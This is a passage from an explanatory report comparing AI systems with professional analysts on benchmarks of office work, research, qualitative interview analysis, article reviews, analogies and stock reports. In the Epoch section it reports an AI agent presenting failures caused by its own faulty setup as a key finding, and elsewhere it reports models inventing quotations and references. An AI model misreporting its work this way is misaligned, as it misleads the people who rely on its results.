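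Another professional in the same occupation then reads the request and the files and ranks the unlabelled products. Each comparison takes over an hour. For each model, three graders judged each of three attempts at a task. The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's.

| Date | Model | Better than or as good as the professional's work |
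|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI gave the 70.9% and GPT-5.5's 84.9% when it released the models. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) calls the 70.9% a "win rate", but it includes ties, so a model that only matched the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called 20% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, for example, it would score 60%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further behind the professionals than 47.6% suggests, though GPT-5.5's 84.9% is well above any plausible score for parity.

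The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a similarly named ranking, GDPval-AA, on the same 220 tasks. The ranking uses an LLM judge instead of experts and compares models only with each other, so a model could rank first and still do worse than every professional.

The blinding in GDPval was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders could have marked AI work down because they disliked AI writing, or up because they liked its polish. Two human graders also agreed on only 71% of comparisons, so any single verdict is unreliable, although the average over hundreds of them is much more reliable.

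Presentation affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work, above all the layout, its win rate rose by 5 points. The prompt also asked for correct and concise work, so better layout may not account for the whole gain.

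### Literature answers and legal research

GDPval covers many kinds of office work, but two other comparisons are specifically about research. In February 2026, Akari Asai and colleagues published a study in *Nature* on OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers and writes cited answers to scientific questions. Experts in fields such as neuroscience and computer science wrote answers to questions that required reading several papers. Other experts then compared the human answers with the AI answers.

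Expert judges preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by experts 51% of the time when it ran on a small open model, and 70% of the time when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's answers only 32% of the time when it lacked OpenScholar's search for papers. Fluent writing can't explain GPT-4o's improvement with OpenScholar, because it wrote fluently in both cases. Length may explain part of it, since OpenScholar's answers were considerably longer than the experts' and so could cover more.

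GPT-4o on its own invented between 78% and 90% of its references, but OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts'. OpenScholar's result is strong evidence that AI research doesn't have to be shallow, at least for questions that published papers can answer.

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, put about 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Accuracy counted for half of each mark and the quality of the cited authorities for 40%. The last 10% depended on whether a lawyer could readily pass the answer on to a client.

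The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the lawyers 71%. ChatGPT matched the specialist products on accuracy but scored about six points lower than they did on authorities, so it was better at reaching correct answers than at supporting them. This is a weakness because a lawyer has to cite the right case as well as state the right rule.

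The companies behind the specialist products chose to take part, so those products may be better than average. A more important limit is that answering a legal question is only part of advising a client, who may not know which question to ask. The lawyers' 69% is still useful because few tests of AI work also grade people by the same criteria. It shows that a score well below 100% can be normal for a professional.

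### When an employer marks the work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over part of his job to AI agents. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* acknowledges that the grading was subjective. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test that grew out of Ho's attempt.

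Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from Epoch's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much context as a new employee would. Each had one attempt per task, with no human help.

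Epoch graded the results against rubrics describing what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. They did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required them to choose an approach or learn from examples.

In one clear case of analysis without testing, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own setup had caused them. An analyst would make the same mistake by treating satellite photographs that failed to download as evidence that Norland's depots were empty.

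In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models and published the results on 17 November (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Hong again tested six models, and none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability, so the result wasn't due to a weak choice of models.

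Hong and colleagues warn that the October score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. They also write that an employee who handed in any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision. That standard is demanding, since managers often send back drafts by good employees, and the lawyers in the Vals study scored only 69% on that study's criteria.

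Average scores are also a poor guide to how often work will pass. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score would be 95%, but it would meet all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be higher. Still, a model that averages 65% could easily produce no acceptable work at all.

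Epoch's choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes each task that models learn to do, only tasks they can't do yet will remain. The result is good evidence that models can't replace Epoch's staff, but it doesn't measure how much of the staff's work models can do.

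### Threat reports and intelligence questions

Open-source intelligence is analysis based on public or commercially available information, such as websites, social media and company records. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in this field and found that two tests of the same skill can lead to opposite conclusions.

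CyberMetric gave 25 models and 30 human experts multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. GPT-4o answered 91.25% correctly, while the experts averaged 72.24%. CyberThreat-Eval bases its tasks on the work of real threat analysts. A model has to pick out the important items from a stream of public material, search further, and write a report that could guide the response to an attack. No model reached a standard that analysts would accept, either in describing complex attackers or in the quality of its reports.

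The contrast suggests that tests of knowledge measure only part of an analyst's skill. Knowing which hacking group uses a certain technique is useful, but it is far from enough to show that the group carried out a particular attack. Analysts have to apply the tradecraft standards on sources and alternatives to reach that conclusion. GPT-4o dates from 2024, however, so the multiple-choice lead has probably grown since then, and newer models may also write better threat reports.

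There is little evidence about reliability. More than twenty of the 74 studies name hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often it occurred in a complete open-source intelligence system. That study found a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. The reviewers also found that researchers had tested AI agents in this field only when nobody was trying to deceive them, which an intelligence service can't assume will be the case.

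Palmieri and colleagues found that most of the research concerns collecting and analysing information, with much less on verification, reporting and support for decisions. A study may therefore show that a tool gathers material faster without showing that the material is true or helps anyone make a better decision. The reviewers chose their studies partly by expert selection, so another team might choose differently, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

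Research on broader strategic questions is at an even earlier stage. In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) expect models to combine satellite images, phone-location data, social media and documents to answer questions now left to intelligence analysts. They ran a small preliminary trial of how much AI helps people with such questions. A trial like this can show that the tools are useful, but not that a model alone would match an experienced analyst.

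### Preferred work can still be unfit to use

GDPval's graders choose between two pieces of work, while Epoch decides whether one piece is good enough. A model can therefore do well by GDPval's standard and badly by Epoch's, even if the graders never make a mistake.

Suppose an agency asks 100 questions about Norland and receives two briefs on each, one from a model and one from an analyst. A brief is fit to use if the agency could act on it without fixing it first. Graders pick the better brief in each pair, with no ties, and always prefer a fit brief to an unfit one.

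| Which briefs are fit to use? | Questions | AI brief preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 45 |
| Only the AI brief | 15 | 15 |
| Only the analyst's brief | 25 | 0 |
| Neither | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **65** |

The AI brief wins 65 of the 100 comparisons, but it is unfit to use on 35 questions, compared with 25 for the analyst's. In 50 of its wins, both briefs are usable and the AI's is slightly better, perhaps because it is clearer or covers more. These wins matter little to the agency, which would do better to rely on the analyst.

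In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which graders had preferred the professional's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, were about 3% of all the ratings. In 23% of cases, the new grader disagreed with the original verdict and thought GPT-5's work was better.

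GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons with professionals' work. If 29% of those losing products were unfit for use, then about 18% of all its products were unfit (0.61 × 0.29). The true share could be higher, because nobody rated the winning products for fitness, and some may have been unfit but still better than a professional's poor work. Nobody rated the professionals' work for fitness either, so we can't say whether they produce unfit work less often.

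GPT-5.5 lost about 15% of comparisons. If its losses were as serious as GPT-5's, only 4 or 5 of its products in every 100 would have been both worse than the professional's and unfit to use. Its losses may well have been more or less serious than that, but this rough estimate suggests that most of its work on GDPval tasks was usable. The difference between preferring work and accepting it therefore can't be the only reason models do so much worse in Epoch's test. Epoch also sets a higher bar for acceptance, and its tasks are harder in other ways.

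Unfit work also costs time, because a customer has to find it. Axios reported that models complete GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster than professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what is left of that advantage when an expert checks the model's work and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. A professional needs 404 minutes on average, GPT-5 about 4.5 minutes, and an expert reviewer 109 minutes. With a 39% win rate, the expected time is:

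4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

That makes the whole process only 1.12 times as fast as having the professional do the task. With the older GPT-4o, it would be slower than using no AI. At GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9%, with the other figures unchanged, the process would be 2.3 times as fast, taking about 175 minutes, most of it spent on checking.

The formula counts all AI work that loses the comparison as work the expert must redo, although much of it was usable. It also leaves out the time that managers spend checking people's work. Both choices understate the time AI saves. But the formula also omits the harm from a catastrophic error that the reviewer misses, which in intelligence or medicine could outweigh all the time saved.

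### Tidy briefs and missing context

The Remote Labor Index shows how much the choice of tasks matters. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with the work a client paid for. As in GDPval, the main score is the share of cases in which the AI's work is at least as good as the person's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, compared with the same model's 84.9% on GDPval.

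Many of the freelance projects involve design or 3D modelling, so GPT-5.5's score of 6.3% does not measure how well it does analysis. But the gap of almost 80 points shows that "as good as a professional" means little unless the task is specified. Scores on the freelance projects are also rising quickly, from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 since then.

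Tests differ in how much of the work is already done when the model starts. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each GDPval task in the prompt, sometimes including where to find the data and how to approach the problem. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. People might also do worse with a vaguer request, but a professional can usually ask the client for the missing details.

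GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Defenders of experienced analysts name tacit knowledge and access to information among analysts' main advantages, so GDPval excludes much of the work on which people would expect to outperform AI. Epoch AI made a similar point about benchmarks of economic value in February 2026. It expected progress on these benchmarks to go with greater economic usefulness, but judged the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs.

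APEX-Agents, a test backed by the AI training company Mercor, recreates the working environments of consultants, investment bankers and lawyers, with the necessary information spread across different tools. In early 2026 the best models got only about 24% of the tasks right, according to Data Phoenix's *A new benchmark backed by Mercor shows AI agents struggle*. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explained that in real jobs nobody provides "all the context in one place". Those models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do much better.

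Sometimes the missing context is a problem the customer doesn't know about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work with 50 cases and 1,789 files, describes a client called Anna who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Owners can exempt up to $250,000 of profit from tax only if they lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale.

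An AI agent correctly concluded that Anna would qualify for the exemption on either date. It didn't mention that the exemption would expire around the end of August 2027, so delaying the sale for long could be very expensive. A grader checking only the question Anna asked would give the answer full marks, but an experienced tax adviser would be expected to mention the deadline. The tests of implicit requirements found the same weakness in research reports.

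Models also do worse on longer tasks. On GDPval in 2025, their win rates were highest for tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Each extra step is another chance to make an error that spoils the later ones. This may partly explain why models do well on single legal questions and worse on complete threat reports, although the reports also demand more judgement. Newer models can work for much longer, so the decline may now begin at longer tasks.

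### Who chose the tasks?

Most of these tests come from organisations with an interest in the result. OpenAI sells the models it tests on GDPval, though a competitor's model led the first results it published. Mercor and Surge AI supply AI developers with training data and human expertise, so they benefit when a test reveals something models still need to learn. Epoch's staff were judging whether AI could do their own jobs, though Epoch has no model to sell. These interests don't make the results wrong, and the choice of tasks probably affects the results more than any bias in the marking.

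OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, generally taking the five in each sector with the highest total pay among those where most work is digital. This gives a broad picture of office work but not of analysis. Intelligence analysts aren't included, and a lawyer's task may be to draft a standard document rather than weigh evidence. Results also differed widely between occupations, so the overall score is a poor guide to any one of them.

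Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise OpenAI's method for a different reason in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They argue that AI affects some parts of the economy much more than others, and that a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models matter most. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law, biology and chip design, and deliberately leaves out government.

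That is a reasonable way to track the progress of expensive models, but it would be a poor way to judge whether they can replace an intelligence analyst. Government analysis involves secret sources, deliberate deception and customers who may act on a single paragraph. Few of the tests that favour AI include any of these, and the open-source intelligence review found hardly any research that measures their effects.

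## Is AI interpretation more generic than human interpretation?

An analysis can be accurate and well sourced and still contain nothing specific to the case. "Norland's leaders are responding to a mix of economic and political pressures," for example, would be true of almost any government. A specific interpretation would be wrong, or at least odd, if applied to another country. Researchers have no answer key for scoring this kind of depth, so they have mostly given people and models the same material and compared their interpretations.

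### Interviews with the same 17 women

Social scientists usually begin analysing interviews by coding them, which means attaching short labels, called codes, to passages. They can invent codes as they read (inductive coding) or start from a list based on theory or on the interview questions (deductive coding). They collect the codes in a codebook, revise it until different people apply it in the same way, and label every transcript. They then look for themes, which are patterns across the codes that help answer the research question.

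In *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*, Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI analyses of interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that causes incontinence. Six researchers, two of them based in Uganda, developed the codebook over three rounds. Four of them then coded the transcripts, and a second person checked each one. Afterwards, the team gave the transcripts to Versa, their university's private version of GPT-4o.

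The codes were similar. The researchers had 54 and Versa 39, of which 35 were equivalent. The themes differed more. For life with a fistula, Versa's themes were "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact", which could have been guessed without reading the interviews. The human themes included "urinary incontinence while sleeping", "wearing a diaper or padding" and "self-hatred". The difference is one of degree, though, because the human themes also included "negative emotions", which is as vague as Versa's.

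The two analyses differ most clearly in how they used the same woman's words. In the human版 analysis, she pads herself with cloths when she can't afford diapers, sometimes has no soap to wash the cloths, and worries about what the neighbours will notice on the washing line. A later Versa analysis quoted her saying "Whoever passes smells them" but left out the cloths, so a reader can't tell what smells or why. Another of its excerpts stopped one sentence before a woman said she had thought of suicide. Versa also dropped "digging" and "jerrycan", words the women used about their daily work, and kept only the general point about physical activity.

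Versa took about 2.5 hours and the researchers about 15, which makes the model six times faster. But the 15 hours cover only the codebook and the writing. Pechilis and colleagues left out another 59 hours that the researchers spent applying codes to the transcripts, because Versa didn't do that step. This is fair as a comparison of similar tasks, but the researchers read the interviews most closely while applying codes, and much of the detail in their analysis probably came from that step.

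The grading favoured the human analysis. Pechilis had coded many of the transcripts, ran Versa and made the first comparison, knowing which analysis was which. The two colleagues who checked the verdicts had led the human analysis, which served as the gold standard. Graders using that standard would have been unlikely to credit an insight that only Versa had. But the missing cloths and the missing sentence about suicide are harder to attribute to the graders' preferences.

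### Invented quotations and overloaded prompts

Half of the quotations about women's experiences in Versa's first analysis were not in the transcripts. One of them, "Emotionally, the respondent faced significant distress and embarrassment due to the fistula," refers to the interviewee in the third person. Versa had analysed each transcript in a separate chat and then written the overall analysis from the 17 results, without the transcripts, so the quotation probably came from one of its own summaries.

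An earlier test went even worse. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot five published sets of health research data. They used a single prompt to request codes, themes, quotations, participant numbers and a report, all within 800 words. On average, 57.5% of Copilot's quotations had no match in the data. Copilot took most of its material from the first two or three pages, although some datasets were more than 150 pages long.

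The same check found no match for 14.8% of the quotations in the original human papers. Some of these may be genuine, because one research team had published only 15 of its 54 interviews, and a real quotation from the other 39 would have no match.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blamed the design of the Copilot test and reanalyzed one of its datasets. That dataset contained interviews and group discussions with parents who had traits of borderline personality disorder and with practitioners who worked with such parents. Copilot had produced eight themes, all about the parents, and eight quotations, of which seven were fabricated and one was altered. De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time, merged duplicate codes in a separate step that kept the quotations attached, and only then asked for themes.

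This produced six themes about the practitioners, and the model picked out 20 of the roughly 60 quotations the original researchers had chosen for their paper. So Copilot's worst failures were avoidable, even with a model that was already old.

The themes remained broad, however. De Paoli's run produced "Emotional Challenges in Parenting" and "Support Systems and Community", while the original researchers had "Legacy of abuse" and "Coping strategy: Façade". De Paoli found a counterpart for most of the original themes, but worked alone and mainly from the labels, and a broad label can easily be matched with many different themes.

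AI analysis isn't always thinner than human analysis. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 redrew a diagram of causes and effects in an obesity prevention programme. The new diagram had a richer set of feedback loops than the human version, though it sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong.

### Refusing on principle

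Jowsey also led an open letter, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), which 419 researchers signed. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who co-wrote the letter, developed an influential form of reflexive thematic analysis. Researchers who use this method examine how their history and position affect what they notice, and treat that examination as part of the analysis instead of trying to remove their own viewpoint.

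The letter mainly argues that such work requires a person with a position to reflect on. Because a model has no position, it argues, using a model contradicts the method in every phase of the analysis, including the first round of coding. The letter also raises social and environmental justice objections, such as the energy that data centres use and the conditions of low-paid workers who help train the models.

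The main argument doesn't depend on the quality of the output. If the method consists of a person examining their own reading, a model that wrote a more perceptive text would still not have carried out the method. For the same reason, the argument doesn't establish whether AI interpretations are generic. It is also weaker for research that uses interviews only to find out which problems people have, because what matters there is whether the findings are correct.

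De Paoli therefore proposes asking instead whether a model's results are close enough to a human analyst's, an approach modelled on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. This avoids a dispute about whether models understand anything. But like grading against an expert's article, it penalises an analysis for including something the human missed.

*Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions. A model agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time about pupils' reasoning. In one disagreement, the model counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The experts had dismissed the anecdote, and had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh, who runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, concludes that a model can prompt reflexivity in researchers even though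 it has none itself.

The anecdote is a good example, but the 96% agreement won't persuade the letter's signatories. Agreement is a sensible measure when analysts sort statements into agreed categories. But reflexive researchers expect two people to read the same interview differently, so they don't treat agreement as a sign of quality.

Other replies accept some of the letter's concerns but not the ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, defend critical and ethically responsible use. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, would distinguish AI-led from human-led analysis. Which of these a study counts as depends largely on whether coding is itself interpretation. Pechilis and colleagues think models may be reliable enough to create the codebook, because the two sets of codes were so similar. But if the choice of codes determines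 what the researcher will notice, a model that drafts them is leading the analysis, even if a person writes the whole report.

### Reviews of academic articles

British university departments often review their own staff's articles to decide which to enter for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that grades research from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) obtained the internal ratings and reports for 58 articles from the University of Sheffield's former Information School. Two staff members had reviewed each article, and the head of the process had combined their comments. Langfeldt and colleagues then gave the official criteria to Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and a smaller version of GPT-4o, and had each model score every article 30 times.

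The models' scores had a moderate positive correlation with the school's ratings, though Gemini's was weaker. When GPT-4o read the full text, its scores averaged about 3.1 for articles the school had rated 1, 3.2 for those rated 2, 3.6 for those rated 3 and 3.7 for those rated 4. The averages rose with the school's ratings, but the scores were clustered near the top of the scale and overlapped heavily. One article the school had rated 2 averaged 3.77, higher than the 3.17 average for one it had rated 4. When Gemini read the articles as PDFs, it gave a score of 3 in 95.2% of 1,740 attempts.

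Two of the researchers also read 15 human and 45 AI reviews. The AI reviews kept to the three official criteria and repeated official phrases such as "internationally excellent", often without explaining why they applied. Small samples and limited generalisability were common complaints. The AI reviews also suggested improvements that nobody had asked for, in one case while giving the top score. The human reviews were shorter and more specific, and sometimes raised other matters, such as whether a lay reader could follow the article.

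A reviewer whose instructions consist of criteria can hardly be faulted for keeping to them. The AI reviews of one study show a more serious weakness. A human reviewer thought the study might be useful where it was done but was unlikely to be noteworthy elsewhere. Gemini credited it with "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue", and GPT-4o rated it "just short of world-leading significance". Authors seldom admit that their results are of only local interest, so a reviewer has to know what the field already finds interesting.

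Langfeldt and colleagues also measured how similar a model's 30 reviews of the same article were. The scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, where 1 means that the texts have the same meaning by this measure. They interpret this as a sign of standardised reviews, but a consistent reviewer should say much the same thing about the same article each time. Comparing reviews of different articles would have been a better test, but they don't report doing this. They also had only one human report per article, so they couldn't compare these scores with the similarity of 30 human reviews. The two researchers' reading of the reviews is better evidence that the AI ones were generic, although they knew which ones were written by AI.

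### Choosing the right analogy

Strategists often have little data on a new problem and reason from a similar case instead. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, published in Strategy Science, gives the example of a drone maker that wants to charge customers by the flight hour. Rolls-Royce, which has charged airlines for jet engines by the hour, is a much better match than the analogy that comes to mind first, the cheap razor with expensive blades. Both the razor company and the drone maker have recurring income, but the razor company profits from the blades, whereas the drone maker would have to pay for the maintenance.

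The experiment tested whether 199 business students and eight language models could choose between analogies. They read two stories and then tried to solve a business problem. In one story, a doctor treats a tumour with several weak beams of radiation that converge on it. The same idea of splitting and converging solves a problem about supplies for a factory. The other story, about dolphins, illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. This story helps with a problem about a staff training programme.

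The researchers measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the analogies someone used that were right. Recall is the share of the occasions for using an analogy on which they used it. These are the results for students who received no hint that the stories might help:

| Story | Used when right | Not used when right | Used when wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 3 | 45 | 4 | 3 ÷ 7 = 43% | 3 ÷ 48 = 6% |
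| Dolphins | 13 | 46 | 0 | 13 ÷ 13 = 100% | 13 ÷ 59 = 22% |

The students rarely used an analogy, but none of them misused the dolphin analogy. Using an analogy indiscriminately makes high recall easy to achieve. If all 107 students had used the radiation story, their recall would have been 100%, but their precision would have been 45% (48 ÷ 107).

After a hint that one of the stories could help, the models' recall rose to about 100%, compared with 20 to 40% for the students. Many of the models also applied the wrong story. The paper concludes that models retrieve analogies widely but match them poorly, and suggests having models propose analogies and people choose among them.

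This conclusion fits older models better than reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With the hint, reasoning models' precision rose from about zero to as much as 90%. The paper says human precision was at least as high, but elsewhere reports it as 70 to 75% with a hint. The reasoning models also solved the problems more often, usually in at least 60% of attempts, while students with a hint solved the factory problem 9% of the time and the training problem 37%. The students were novices, so experienced strategists might well have done better.

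Some of the reasoning models applied the radiation story to the training problem and wrongly concluded that each department needs its own programme. That advice is coherent and would be plausible for almost any organisation, but it misses the survivorship bias in this organisation's evidence.

### A fixed limit, or too little context?

Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that training makes a model better at reproducing points that recur often, which is some reason to expect models to be generic by default. For example, thousands of reviews complain about an inadequate literature review, but very few discuss a particular verb form in Old Norse. Better instructions can change this default, however, and several of these studies varied what the model received.

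The one-sentence hint had the largest effect. With it, reasoning models went from very poor to fairly good at matching analogies, so their earlier failure can't have been a fixed limit. The hint also led models to force an analogy where none fitted, perhaps because they treated "you can use one of the stories" as an instruction.

Giving the model more material had less effect on depth. When Pechilis and colleagues gave Versa the human codebook, most of its 11 excerpts were genuine quotations, though two were paraphrases and it credited one to the wrong woman. It also added the theme "coping mechanisms". But its other themes, "physical symptoms and impact" and "emotional distress", were no more specific than before, and this analysis also left out the cloths.

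Langfeldt and colleagues compared reviews based on the full article with reviews based only on its title and abstract. With only the abstract, GPT-4o sometimes criticised authors for omitting details that were in the article. The full text prevented such mistakes but didn't bring the scores measurably closer to the human ratings. The researchers conclude that the scores are guesses rather than evaluations.

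But none of these additions supplied the context that the people had. A codebook is mostly a list of labels and can't replace two colleagues who know Uganda. The Sheffield reviewers knew their field and could see who had written each article, while the researchers had removed authors' names and journal details from the models' copies. The weak effect of extra material is therefore poor evidence that a model with the right background would still be generic.

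The models were also old, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Mollick made his Auden website with a much newer model, and its faults took only minutes to fix. This suggests that prompting is the explanation, but Mollick is an expert user who knew what was missing.

A better experiment would give a current model the fistula transcripts twice, once alone and once with the interviewers' field notes, records of the team's discussions and examples of strong analyses from other projects. People new to the project would do the same task both ways. Independent readers who didn't know who wrote each theme would then try to tell which of several illnesses it came from. A theme like "wearing a diaper or padding" would help them much more than "emotional distress", which could come from any of the illnesses.

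If the model's themes became as recognisable as those of people given the same notes, its earlier vagueness probably came from a lack of context. The problem would be the model itself if it stayed vague while the newcomers improved. Readers would also need to check each theme against the transcripts, because an invented detail can be very specific.

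## Are the conclusions right when events settle them?

Comparing forecasts with events, such as a company's profits or an election result, tests whether an analysis has substance without relying on graders, who can be swayed by a polished style. When researchers compared stock reports by 2025 AI systems with professional ones, the results were mixed. In forecasting contests on world events, the best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters.

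### Stock reports by two firms and four AI systems

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank JPMorganChase, examined 25 large US companies in technology, finance and health care. The researchers collected 100 professional reports from two research firms, which they call Firm A and Firm B. The firms had published these reports shortly before the companies announced their results for the first two quarters of fiscal 2025.

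Deep research systems from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity then wrote reports on the same companies and quarters. OpenAI's ran on o3, Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's on Grok 4, all now well behind the leading models. Each prompt included a detailed outline of what the firm's own reports contain.

GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). These are the averages for Firm A and for the AI reports that followed its outline:

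| Report | Coverage | Assumptions | Coherence | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 2.73 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.73 | 2.84 |
| Gemini | 2.09 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.31 |
| Perplexity | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| OpenAI | 2.00 | 1.45 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 2.02 |
| Grok | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.02 |

Depth here means explaining causes, dealing with uncertainty and showing what the analysis means for an investor. One professional report valued a company's shares at $175 if antitrust action damaged its search business and $266 if it kept its dominance. An AI report gave a single target of $210. The AI reports also contradicted themselves between sections. One assumed that revenue would grow by 8% a year, but its table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion in 2022 to $250 billion in 2029, which is 9.9% a year. Haque and colleagues suspect that the systems research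 each section separately and never reconcile the results.

Firm A did no better than the AI systems at stating and justifying its assumptions, and none of them did well. Small gaps in the table mean little. Nearly all the AI averages are exact tenths, which suggests that each is based on only about ten reports.

Firm B's lead was much smaller, at 1.96 overall compared with 1.78 for Gemini. The AI systems' scores fell by about half a point when they followed Firm B's outline instead of Firm A's. One likely reason is that the judge's list of expected sections closely matches Firm A's format, including headings for "bulls", "bears" and "economic moat" (a company's lasting advantage over competitors). The grades therefore partly depend on how closely a report follows one firm's house style. All four AI systems scored higher when using Firm A's format than Firm B's professionals did, so there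 is no single professional standard for AI to reach.

The choice of judge also mattered a lot. Haque and colleagues compared each model's verdicts on pairs of AI reports, covering eight of the companies, with those of eight experts. GPT-5's verdicts matched the experts' on 80% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4's on 31%. That is a good reason to prefer GPT-5, but the main comparison depends on it also grading professionals' reports as an expert would, and this check covered only AI reports.

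### Checking the claims in the stock reports

Haque and colleagues also checked whether the pages cited in the AI reports supported the claims. With Firm A's outline, the cited page supported 86% of OpenAI's claims, 76% of Perplexity's, 70% of Gemini's and 53% of Grok's. With Firm B's outline, Gemini's share dropped to 45%, largely because many of its links were too general or wouldn't open. Gemini had the best quality grades on both outlines, so a reader who chose by writing quality would have picked one of the worse-supported reports.

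Some of the failures were factual errors. One report said a British regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited page gave the date as 3 November. Other failures were true statements whose citations didn't support them, such as Amazon's share count, which was linked to a page that never mentions it.

The professional reports seldom cite anything, so GPT-5.2 searched the web for evidence. It confirmed 76% of Firm A's claims, couldn't verify 19% and marked 5% as wrong, although some of those "errors" came from rounding or conflicting sources. The figures for Firm B add up to only 56%, so at least one must be a misprint. This check was easier to pass than the one for AI reports, because any page on the web could support a claim. The results therefore don't show that Firm A was more accurate than OpenAI's system. A customer can still check the AI report more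 easily, because it cites sources.

### Profits and share prices

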